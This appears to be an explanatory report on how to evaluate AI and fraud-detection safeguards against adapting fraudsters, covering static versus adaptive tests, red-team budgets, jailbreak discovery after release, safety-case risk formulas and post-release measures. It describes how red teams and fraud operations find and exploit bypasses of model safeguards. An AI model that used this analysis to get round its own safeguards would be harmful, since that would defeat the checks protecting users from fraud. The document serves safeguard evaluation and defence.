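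The distinction affects what the bank should do. If generators have improved, it can retrain the detector on recent fakes and expect the gain to last until the generators change again. If fraudsters are testing their videos against the detector, the gain from retraining will fade sooner, so the bank should also limit repeated attempts and reveal less about why a video failed.

A fraudster can also avoid the detector by using nothing synthetic. One defendant in the $129 million case allegedly posed as British lawyers by reading from a handwritten script. If he used his own voice, there was nothing for the detector to find in that part of the fraud, but a call to the law firm's published number would still have exposed it.

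## What a fixed test of a safeguard can and cannot show

Developers often test a safeguard by running it on a collection of fraudulent requests and counting how many it stops. This is a *static evaluation*, a test on a set of attempts that does not change in response to the safeguard. The older benchmarks on which deepfake detectors scored well were also static evaluations. The result can be accurate for the attempts in the collection, but it becomes misleading when a developer, a bank or a regulator treats it as a forecast of how much fraud the safeguard will stop once fraudsters have had a chance to adapt to it.

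### The argument against relying on a fixed test

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fixed test measures the block rate on a sample that somebody chose.
2. Operations that a safeguard blocks change what they do.
3. They keep the changes that work.
4. The measured rate therefore overstates later protection.

A fixed test measures a safeguard's block rate on a chosen sample. Evidence is still needed that the sample resembles real attempts and that the scoring is sound. In *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on rejecting fraudulent incoming messages. When another model checked whether each rejection really identified a fraud, the estimated success rate fell by up to 30 percentage points in some runs. The messages were the same, so the whole difference came from the scoring.

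To show that a fraud operation changes after being blocked, a researcher needs the date of the block and a record of what the operation did before and after it. There is good evidence of this kind for the internet connections of the Myanmar compounds, but little for safeguards on AI models, because developers rarely report what an operation did after a ban.

Operations can keep the changes that work without understanding why they work. Suppose ten teams each try a new script and only two of the scripts get past a filter. If the other eight teams run out of money, only the two working scripts will still be in use a month later. A few insiders described prompt libraries, but these are only weak evidence that managers deliberately keep the scripts that work.

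Concluding that fraudsters have adapted to a safeguard takes the most evidence, because someone has to leave the safeguard unchanged, measure it again on later attempts, and work out why the result differs. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) comes close. It follows an unchanged fraud detector through four successive periods, in which the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. (F1 combines the share of frauds a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.) Retrained versions did 6–10% better but also declined. The largest drop came as fraud fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases, which makes correct alarms rarer even if no fraudster has changed methods. That can explain only part of the decline, and the rest could come from adaptation or any other change in the data.

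Some phishing detectors have held their performance better over time. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports that a detector trained on data nearly five years old lost only about 10% of its performance on websites collected in January 2026. The email detector in *AURA* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.98 on phishing from 2017 and 0.92 on phishing from 2025. The legitimate emails in that test came from Enron, a company that collapsed in 2001, so telling them apart from phishing may have been easier than it would be in a modern inbox.

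These results are evidence against the idea that every detector becomes useless within months. But as with the deepfake detectors, they are weak evidence about adaptation, because phishers had presumably never encountered these research systems. Phishers would have more reason to change their methods if a detector protected millions of inboxes.

### How a 90% block rate can avert 36% of losses

A modest drop in the block rate can greatly reduce the money saved, because some crews steal far more than others. In an invented example, a filter at first blocks 90% of every crew's attempts. A fifth of the crews, who had caused 60% of all losses, then adapt and steal as much as they did before the filter.

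| | Share of crews | Share of losses without the filter | Block rate after adaptation | Share of all losses averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews that don't adapt | 80% | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Crews that adapt | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| All crews | 100% | 100% | 72% | 36% |

The 72% is calculated on the assumption that every crew makes the same number of attempts. If a bank counted blocked attempts again after the crews had adapted, its figure would therefore still be twice the share of losses it was preventing.

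The general formula is:

L = b × (1 − w × r)

L is the share of losses averted, b is the original block rate, w is the share of losses that the adapting crews cause, and r is the share of their lost income that they recover. If the adapting crews recover only half of their lost income, the filter averts 63% of losses. If they recover all of it but cause only 20% of losses, the filter averts 72%.

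So the result depends heavily on w, which has no good estimate for real fraud. Large operations can afford technicians and spare accounts, which suggests that the crews that adapt also steal the most. But large operations also have more workers to retrain, and some may earn too much from an old method elsewhere to bother adapting. The formula includes only the defended customers' losses, so the net benefit is smaller if some of the blocked fraud moves to other people.

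### A spam filter that expects a response

Computer scientists were studying this problem long before chatbots. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes filtering as a game between a classifier, which sorts spam from legitimate mail, and an adversary, which can alter spam before sending it but can't alter legitimate mail. The adversary gains when spam gets through, but each alteration reduces its net gain.

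The ordinary filter in their experiments gives every word a score, depending on how much more often it appears in spam than in honest mail. It adds up the scores and blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of alterations that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

Here x is the original message, x′ is the altered one, W is the cost of changing x into x′, and ΔU is the adversary's gain from getting a message through.

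A defender who knows the adversary's costs can do the same calculation in reverse. When a message arrives, the improved filter works out which spam messages the adversary would have disguised in that form, and adds up how common they are:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the adversary would send as x′

A message that looks innocent becomes suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for a lot of common spam.

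Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on mail from a linguistics mailing list, which included 481 spam messages.

| What the adversary can do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | Not reported |
| Add words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Add words, at a cost per letter | 477 of 481 | 94 of 481 |
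| Replace words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The ordinary filter blocks 80% of spam in a static evaluation, but none when an adversary can add words. The results are less extreme when the adversary swaps words for synonyms, because few words have a suitable synonym and so there are fewer possible changes.

The researchers also let the filter and the adversary keep responding to each other. After the adversary added certain innocent words to its spam, the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. The adversary then dropped those words, the filter began to treat them as innocent again, and the adversary went back to using them. The filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the game went on.

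The complete failure of the ordinary filter is a worst case, because the adversary knows the score of every word. A scam worker usually knows only that an account has disappeared. The improved filter has an equally unrealistic advantage, because it is given the exact cost to the adversary of each alteration and the exact earnings from a successful message. Real defenders have to guess these figures, and they will do worse if they guess wrong. The model also leaves out ways that fraud operations can adapt without changing the message, such as buying a new account, switching to another AI model or giving up on one target and writing to the next.

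### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a more general theory that doesn't require an adversary. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can instead make a predicted jam less likely if drivers avoid that road. Fraud filters resemble the traffic forecast, since fraudsters avoid whatever the filters treat as fraud.

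In the theory, θ stands for the model in use and D(θ) for the data that people produce while it is in use. A loss function, ℓ, measures the model's error on each case, Z. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In a static evaluation, the testers instead draw Z from D(θ₀), where θ₀ is the model in use when they collected the sample. The performative risk minus the static evaluation's error is the amount by which the test underestimates the model's error once it is deployed.

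The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, which changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this cycle settles on a model that retraining no longer changes. The data must not react too strongly, so the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) can be at most ε times the distance between the two models. If the loss function is also smooth and curved enough to have one clear minimum, retraining settles whenever

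ε < γ / β

where γ measures how curved the loss function is and β limits how sharply its slope can change. In a simulation with loan applicants who adjusted their details to look more creditworthy, retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large.

Fraud may well break the condition, because a small change in a filter can make a whole group switch methods at once. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a sudden switch, in which the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts more than one half and always 1 if it predicts less. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. In an invented equivalent, every crew has two cover stories and uses whichever one the current filter doesn't look for. If a developer retrained it each month on last month's scams, the filter would score 100% in every static evaluation but catch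 nothing after each release.

Economists encountered this difficulty much earlier. A later review of the field, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes Oskar Morgenstern's view that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. Other scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes, provided the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. But such a match doesn't guarantee good protection, because a filter could predict fraudsters' behaviour as well as any filter can, even after they adapt to it, and still miss most of their messages.

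Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. But fraudsters remember, so a bank that goes back to last year's filter will face people who already know how to beat it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) extends the theory to data that also depend on earlier models, and points out that different groups adapt at different speeds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on past models in any way. That fits fraud better, but because the theory permits every response, a defender can't use it to predict how fraudsters will respond.

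According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), adversarial attacks can be seen as a case of performative prediction. But the general theory leaves out some detail that matters in practice. D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ, can change in the same way whether crews have learned to evade a filter, gone out of business or moved to another bank. Retraining also requires finding out which of the messages that got through were fraudulent, and many victims never report them.

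### Offenders who don't or can't adapt

Many offenders may not respond to defences at all. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of 1,300 phishing kits seen between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 284 (21.8%) had no means of evading detection. Another 126 turned away visitors using almost identical lists of network addresses, apparently copied from a common source. Methods of evasion hardly changed over that period. If most fraudsters work like this, a filter that catches them in a test will probably keep catching them.

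The researchers could study only kits that somebody had found, and they acknowledge that undetected kits may be more sophisticated. More than half of the kits came from a single three-month period, which limits what the collection can show about change over time. A criminal who loses a phishing page can also restore the business by putting the same kit on a new domain, without changing the code.

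Even if most offenders never adapt, those who do may cause most of the losses, as in the example of the crews. Ousat and colleagues' approach could help to measure this. Over 101 days, they read messages that some of the kits sent to their operators and found 370 card numbers stolen by 33 kits. Researchers could compare each kit's evasion methods with the number of cards it stole to find out whether the kits that are hardest to detect also do the most harm.

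Adapting also costs money. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that cost is the main brake on criminals who attack for profit. They can continue only if

E[G] − C > 0

where E[G] is the average gain from an attack, counting failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning stolen access into money.

A filter can succeed even if there is a way around it. In an invented example, a fraud campaign costs $800 and brings in $1,000. A filter cuts the income to $100, and a workaround that would restore it costs $300 per campaign. The crew would lose $100 on each campaign even with the workaround, so it should give up. A tester who found the workaround might report that the filter had failed, even though it had ended the fraud.

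AI may have weakened this limit since Herley wrote. In his example, an attack works on one person in 10,000 but is profitable only if one attempt in 20 succeeds. The criminal then needs some sign that is 500 times as common among suitable victims as among everyone else. If AI made attempts so cheap that one success in 2,000 was profitable (an invented figure), a sign five times as common would be enough. Herley also wrote that frauds requiring long manipulation of each victim are hard to expand, because every new victim takes more labour. A language model that can hold the conversation removes much of that labour.

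The defender also benefits from the time crews take to adapt. If the adapting crews in the earlier example need three months to recover, the filter averts 90% of losses during those months and 36% during the next nine. Over the year it averts 49.5%, assuming losses would otherwise have been steady.

### Comparing safeguards with a fixed test

Fixed tests are the best way to find a regression, where a new version of a model does worse than the old one. Because both versions are tested on the same attempts, differences between the attempts can't explain the result.

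Fixed tests can also reveal large differences between models. *Fraud-R1* (2025) tests how well models resist fraud aimed at their users, using 8,564 fraudulent samples that include impersonation, fake job postings and online relationships. Jiang and colleagues report that the 15 models in the original study withstood between 38.9% and 92.6% of the frauds. Those models are now old, but a gap that wide would have mattered to anyone choosing between them. The ranking would last only if fraudsters found the models about equally hard to get round. In an invented example, a filter that blocks 90% of scams by recognising phrases may soon do worse than one that blocks 80% by recognising bank accounts.

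In Jiang and colleagues' own experiment, adaptation seemed to make little difference. They compared scripted scams with ones in which software rewrote each message according to whether the model had refused, asked a question or complied. They scored the models by the share of frauds they had refused by the end of each of four rounds, averaged over the rounds. The score was 0.847 against the script and 0.838 against the adaptive attacker, a difference well within the margin of error.

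The attacker had few chances to adapt. Its first message always came from the script, the models refused 77.5% of the frauds at that point, and a refusal ended the conversation. A real operation could use what it learned from a refusal on the next target. Jiang and colleagues note that broader safety research on language models has emphasised testing with adversaries who adapt.

The experiment also shows why a comparison has to include honest messages. When the researchers gave the models a summary of links between the accounts and organisations involved, the score against scripted scams rose to as much as 0.978, but the models also rejected 84–89% of honest conversations, up from 36%. A comparison based only on the fraud score would have favoured a defence that few customers could tolerate.

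A bad result in a fixed test is usually easier to interpret than a good one. If a safeguard misses frauds that operations already commit, it is weak even before anyone tries to evade it. The commercial filters that caught 0% of romance scams were unsuitable for the job even if scammers never adapted to them. The main exception is when testers have filled the sample with unusually difficult cases, because a low score may then be a poor guide to how the safeguard handles ordinary fraud.

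### Scams that no single message gives away

Those filters checked one message at a time, which would be a fault even if scammers never adapted. *Fraud-R1* makes a similar criticism of earlier tests, many of which only had a model classify a single email or job advertisement.

A filter with a low error rate on single messages can also have a high error rate on whole conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, and that one flag is enough to mark a whole conversation as a scam. If the errors are independent, an honest conversation of 200 messages has an 87% chance of a false alarm. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the filter far less sensitive, and it would then miss more scams.

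Gressel and colleagues recommend following how a conversation develops. Intimacy that grows unusually fast and is followed by talk of investments is more informative than any single affectionate message. But a model that can read the whole exchange will not necessarily recognise such a pattern. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell that a scammer was about to reach the final stage, such as a demand for payment. They assembled 11,573 scam conversations from reports people had sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation.

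| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Counting the turns so far | 77.6% |
| BERT, a small language model trained on these conversations | 83.4% |
| Four large language models without such training | 63.3–69.9% |

The deepfake study also used AUC, which is given here in percent, so guessing would score 50%. The large models did worse than a rule that ignored the words and counted turns. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. BERT did modestly better than counting, which shows that the words contain some useful information about timing.

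An AI model reconstructed the test's conversations from accounts that victims wrote after they knew or suspected that they had met a scammer. Every conversation was a scam, so the results show how well the methods judged when the demand was near, but not how well they could tell a scam from a real friendship, which a bank or messaging company would also need to do.

Defenders also rarely have the whole conversation, because scammers move targets to other apps and hand them to senior staff for the final stage. A test on complete transcripts can therefore overstate what a dating site or an AI developer would catch, even if the scammers don't change their script.

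## Evaluating safeguards against fraudsters who respond

When a filter blocks a scam message, the scammer can rewrite it and send it again. An *adaptive evaluation* tests a safeguard against the rewritten message too. The attackers, called a *red team*, see the results, change their approach and try again within a stated budget.

A test can include many messages without being adaptive. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests an AI model that follows a conversation between a renter and a possible scammer and can step in at up to five points. The scammer's messages are fixed in advance, so a warning has no effect on what the scammer writes next.

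### The parts of an adaptive evaluation

An adaptive evaluation has six parts, and a poor choice in any of them can distort the result.

| Part | What it adds | What a poor choice does |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic fraud goal | A clear point at which the attack has succeeded | If any answer counts as success, the red team can win with text that no scammer could use |
| A budget of money and time | A price for getting round the safeguard | A tiny budget makes every safeguard look strong, and an unlimited one makes every safeguard look useless |
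| The feedback an offender would get | A chance to learn from each block | Too much explanation speeds up the red team, and too little slows it down |
| Permission to use substitutes | A measure of what the operation really loses | Without it, the test treats a blocked operation as helpless |
| Several rounds | A measure of how long protection lasts | With only one round, the red team can't use what it learned |
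| A defender who may respond | Credit for bans and repairs | A frozen safeguard looks worse than one that its developer keeps repairing |

Testers can't defraud anyone, so they need a safe substitute for the fraudster's goal. Gressel and colleagues, for example, asked volunteers to install a harmless app. In the adaptive test by Jiang and colleagues, software checked that each rewritten message still pursued the original fraud. Without that check, the attacker could have got past the safeguard by making the message innocent.

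The red team's skill matters as much as the time it spends. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) had one AI model play a fraudulent caller and another play a bank's customer-service agent. They avoided using models with strong safety training, such as Claude Fable 5, as the caller because those models often declined to play a fraudster, which would have made the bank's agent look safer than it was. They instead used GPT-5.4 Nano, which played the part reliably but may be less persuasive than a practised criminal.

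The red team should learn of refusals and bans when an offender would, and be told no more about the reasons.

A developer that ignores substitutes can greatly overestimate a safeguard's effect. In the earlier example, leaving out other models would have raised the estimated cost of a ban from $9,600 to $60,000.

### Average protection between repairs

With several rounds and a defender who may respond, an evaluator can measure how long fraudsters take to find a bypass and how long the bypass keeps working. The average block rate over one cycle is then:

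(days before bypass × rate before + days until repair × rate after) ÷ total days

In this invented example, fraudsters find a way round each safeguard after 10 days.

| | Before the bypass | After the bypass | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 95% for 10 days | 20% for 60 days | (950 + 1,200) ÷ 70 = 31% |
| Safeguard B | 80% for 10 days | 20% for 3 days | (800 + 60) ÷ 13 = 66% |

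Over a full cycle, B does more than twice as well as A because its developer repairs it in 3 days instead of 60, but a static evaluation would favour A. A short adaptive evaluation could also favour A. If both safeguards start on the same day and each of B's repairs holds for another 10 days, A's running average stays ahead until the sixteenth day.

The ranking reverses if A's developer repairs it faster. A averages 67% with a 6-day repair, which is higher than B's average, but 64% with a 7-day repair, which is lower. Even with a 60-day repair, A would rank above B if it worked for more than 96 days before each bypass. Raising A's initial block rate from 95% to 99% would add less than one percentage point to its average.

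The formula weights every day equally, but fraudsters probably make more attempts while a bypass works. If they make three times as many on those days, the average per attempt falls to 24% for A and 52% for B. The formula also assumes that each repair restores the original block rate. The days until repair include the time before the developer notices the bypass, so a developer that stops testing after release may take much longer to repair a safeguard than it expects.

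### The AI Security Institute's five steps

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recommends testing safeguards regularly after release. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, divides a developer's work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which offenders they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
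2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from red teams, static evaluations and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new ways round the safeguards will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

The second step covers three types of safeguard. System safeguards limit what users can get from a model, access safeguards keep offenders from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Safeguard B did better than A entirely because of maintenance.

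The first step matters a good deal for fraud, because a rule against using the model for fraud is too vague to test. A developer could instead require that a scam compound with 20 paid accounts be unable to use the model to write to targets for more than three days in any month (these figures are invented). A red team can try to break that requirement, and the result will depend on bans and repairs as well as refusals.

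The five steps do not specify how good a result has to be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers one possible answer, which the institute developed with several outside researchers.

### From a red team's hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate risk from the effort its red team needs to get around its safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns beginners with less than $30,000 who try to cause large-scale harm.

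Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to that harm. The developer keeps these from the people building the safeguards, who then can't tune them to the test. Red-team members try to get useful answers to the requests, in any order and any wording. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting round the safeguards.

Bans would keep interrupting the red team's work, so the developer measures their effect separately. In the main test, it tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second red team helps determine how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Testers can't use illegal methods, so experts estimate how long those would take.

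The red team must also want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. They would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, because shareholders would gain from a successful release.

The developer then works out how many offenders would put up with the extra effort. Suppose an offender makes Q requests a day with an unprotected model, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days. Then:

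p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t days with the unprotected model, and p_post(t) is the chance with the protected one. The offender makes the same progress as before, but later. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how many days offenders are willing to spend. To find the harm that a protected model adds, the developer calculates R with that model and subtracts R without any model.

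As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, and everyone who finishes succeeds.

| What they use | Days needed | People who persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 30 | 60 |
| Protected model | 75 | 10 |
| No model | 80 | 8 |

The unprotected model adds 52 successes a year, and the protected one adds 2. The figures in the last column are the weakest, because experts have to guess how long people would persist. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model's parameters are highly uncertain.

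They expect the estimate to change after release, because many more people will then look for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The red team therefore keeps working and also searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks others have found. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

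Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they checked it with a simulation in which a jailbreak that works on any request suddenly appears. In that simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a response within one month was fast enough.

### Why fraud needs a different calculation

A month would be too slow for most fraud. The simulated beginners need a long time before they can do any harm, whereas a fraud operation can take money on the day it finds a bypass. Even in romance scams, which last for weeks or months, a compound has targets at every stage, so a bypass immediately helps with those who are about to pay. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open question. For fraud, it makes more sense to add up the losses for each day that a bypass works than to ask when the risk will cross a limit.

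The calculation also assumes that offenders work independently. In a fraud-as-a-service market, one seller can find a bypass and sell it to many customers. If finding it takes 200 hours (an invented figure), a fraudster working alone spends all 200, but a seller with 1,000 customers spends only 12 minutes per customer. An evaluator should therefore divide the red team's hours by the number of people likely to share the bypass.

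The developer should also compare the protected model with the operation's next best option, not with having no model at all.

### What developers and evaluators test in 2026

Much of the formal work on misuse safeguards concerns catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government agency NIST, has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring how to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. Scams together cost many billions of dollars a year, but a scam that takes one person's savings isn't a catastrophe in this sense.

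Some of the most detailed adaptive tests concern cyber attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes an AI attacker that can call the protected model up to 400 times. The attacker finds out when a safeguard blocks it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. Software then checks whether the attacker has achieved a specific goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, inside a closed test system.

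Anthropic also hired outside testers from Trajectory Labs, who spent about 74 hours on the model and got a working attack in four sessions, each with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well alone. If so, the protected model contributed almost nothing to those attacks, and fraudsters could substitute a weaker one. Evaluators could check this by repeating the sessions with only the weaker model.

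The same document reports tests of harmful requests in 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. In the longer conversations, another Claude model plays a user and follows policy experts' instructions on what to ask for and how. Anthropic's written discussion of the results covers subjects such as illegal drugs, violent extremism and influence operations, so readers learn little about fraud from it.

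The AI Security Institute study *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 language models responded to requests for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. Each conversation had 12 prompts, two for each of six stages from planning to expansion. The researchers wrote all the prompts in advance and did not adapt them to the models' answers, so the evaluation was static.

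Researchers scored each answer for how directly a criminal could use it, from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that does the work almost unaided. Overall, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning they contained ready-to-use material. Among models retrained not to refuse, 22.5% of answers scored 4 or more. Answers to requests with an innocent explanation scored 0.86 points higher on average than answers to openly criminal requests.

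These low scores come from a test of how much useful information and material a model gives someone planning a fraud. The managers of a scam compound already know how to run a fraud, and a model helps them mostly by letting them write to more people in more languages. The models could therefore still have been useful to a compound despite their low scores. To measure that benefit, an evaluator would have to count how many conversations a worker can handle with and without the model.

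The results do help in choosing substitutes. On requests with an innocent explanation, a retrained version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model scored an average of 3.26, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.45. Anyone can download and run the Llama model, so a red team testing Claude's safeguards should be allowed to use it too.

FraudBench tests a bank's defence rather than a developer's safeguard against misuse. The four AI agents that Pai and Xian tested resisted between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 attacks. In 17 of these attacks, the caller's first attempt fails or reveals something suspicious, and the caller then switches to a request that would normally be acceptable. All four agents did worse on these 17 than on the others. The agent with the best overall result resisted 53% of the 17 and 67% of the rest, while the agent with the worst resisted 24% and 54%.

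Each attack ran only once, so luck may explain some of the differences between agents. The attacks also follow a script, including the changes of plan, so the caller can't develop a new approach after each failure. The researchers had not yet tested the agents with honest customers, so nobody knows how many of these customers the agents would turn away.

The bank's agents also had an unrealistic advantage because the test gave them the relevant policy documents. When the best agent had to find the rules among 698 documents, it resisted only 51% of the attacks. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst agents.

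None of these tests combines a fraud goal with an attacker who can invent new approaches, permission to use other models, and a defender who makes repairs. An AI developer could run such a test with existing methods. For example, it could give contractors $5,000, 20 paid accounts and three months to keep up scam conversations with simulated targets in five languages (these figures are invented). The contractors could switch to other models, while the developer banned accounts and repaired safeguards as usual. The developer would measure how many days the contractors could use its model and how much each conversation cost them.

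### Measures after release

A red team only imitates offenders, so developers also need figures on real ones.

| Measure | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first misuse to ban | The AI developer | It leaves out operations that the developer never catches |
| Share of banned groups that return | Several AI developers, each with a part | Groups can return under new identities |
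| Cost per successful fraud | Police with seized records, and researchers who follow market prices | Costs also change for reasons unrelated to the safeguard |
| Victim losses across platforms | Banks, exchanges, platforms and police | Investigators rarely know which AI model an operation used |

Suppose 100 operations start using a model on the same day. The developer bans 60 of them after an average of 8 days and misses the other 40, which are still active after 90 days. The developer would report an average time to ban of 8 days, but by then the 100 operations would have used the model for an average of nearly 41 days.

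Reports from outsiders can show how much fraud a developer misses. If banks and police identify 50 fraud accounts, and the developer had already banned 20 of them, its own monitoring catches roughly 40% of fraud accounts (these figures are also invented). The true share is lower if outsiders mostly find careless operations, since the developer finds those easily too.

To measure how many banned groups return, a developer has to decide whether a new account belongs to an old group, and it will often be unsure. So it could publish a range. The lower figure would count only strong matches, such as a shared payment account, and the higher one would also count accounts that work in a similar way.

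The cost per successful fraud is an operation's total spending divided by the number of frauds that succeed. In an invented example, an operation spends $20,000 a month and defrauds 40 people, at a cost of $500 per fraud. After a new safeguard, it spends $24,000 a month and defrauds 30 people, at a cost of $800 per fraud. If each fraud brings in $5,000, the operation is still very profitable, but its monthly profit has fallen from $180,000 to $126,000.

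Outsiders can estimate some costs from the prices of accounts and tools, but success rates are much harder to find. The news report *We set out to craft a phishing scam* cites a finding by the security company Proofpoint that 5.8% of test scam emails succeeded when its clients sent them to their own employees. Nobody knows the rate for real criminals, though records from inside scam compounds might show it.

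Losses to victims matter most, but they are the hardest to connect with any one safeguard. Loss figures need to cover several banks and platforms, because a safeguard may only move fraud from one to another. Mai and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely specify which AI model the criminals used or how existing defences performed. Police and banks could start recording both whenever they have the evidence, for example when they seize a scammer's computer.

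### Missing comparison groups and private data

All four measures require an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard. A developer could apply a new safeguard to a random half of its accounts in one month and to the other half in the next. Its existing bans would continue in both halves, so it wouldn't need to let known scammers keep operating. But operations with accounts in both halves could move their work to the unprotected half.

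Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half would have had 100 frauds without the new safeguard. The safeguard stops 40 in the protected half, and 20 of those move to the other half.

| | Expected without the safeguard | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected half | 100 | 60 |
| Unprotected half | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 180 |

If the developer compared the two halves, it would conclude that the safeguard had prevented 60 frauds, when it had prevented only 20. Comparing the total with the previous month's would avoid that mistake, but other changes that month could affect the result. The developer could also reduce the error in comparing the halves by keeping accounts it can link to each other in the same half, although it will miss some links.

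The data for a full comparison are spread across companies that can't freely share them. An independent body could match a few details from each company's data and publish only totals, but it would need legal permission and the companies' cooperation.

### Publishing results without helping offenders

A published evaluation can teach offenders which attacks work, so Mai and colleagues give their prompts and detailed scoring rules only to verified researchers. Pai and Xian recommend keeping part of a benchmark hidden because developers could train their models on the published attacks. Later models may then score better without being any harder to deceive in other ways.

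Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could publish the red team's goal and budget, the number of rounds and the average block rate, and show the successful attacks only to independent reviewers. Repair times need more care, because if a developer announces that it usually takes 60 days to repair a safeguard, an operation that finds a bypass knows roughly how long the bypass will work. The developer could withhold that figure until it has replaced the safeguard.
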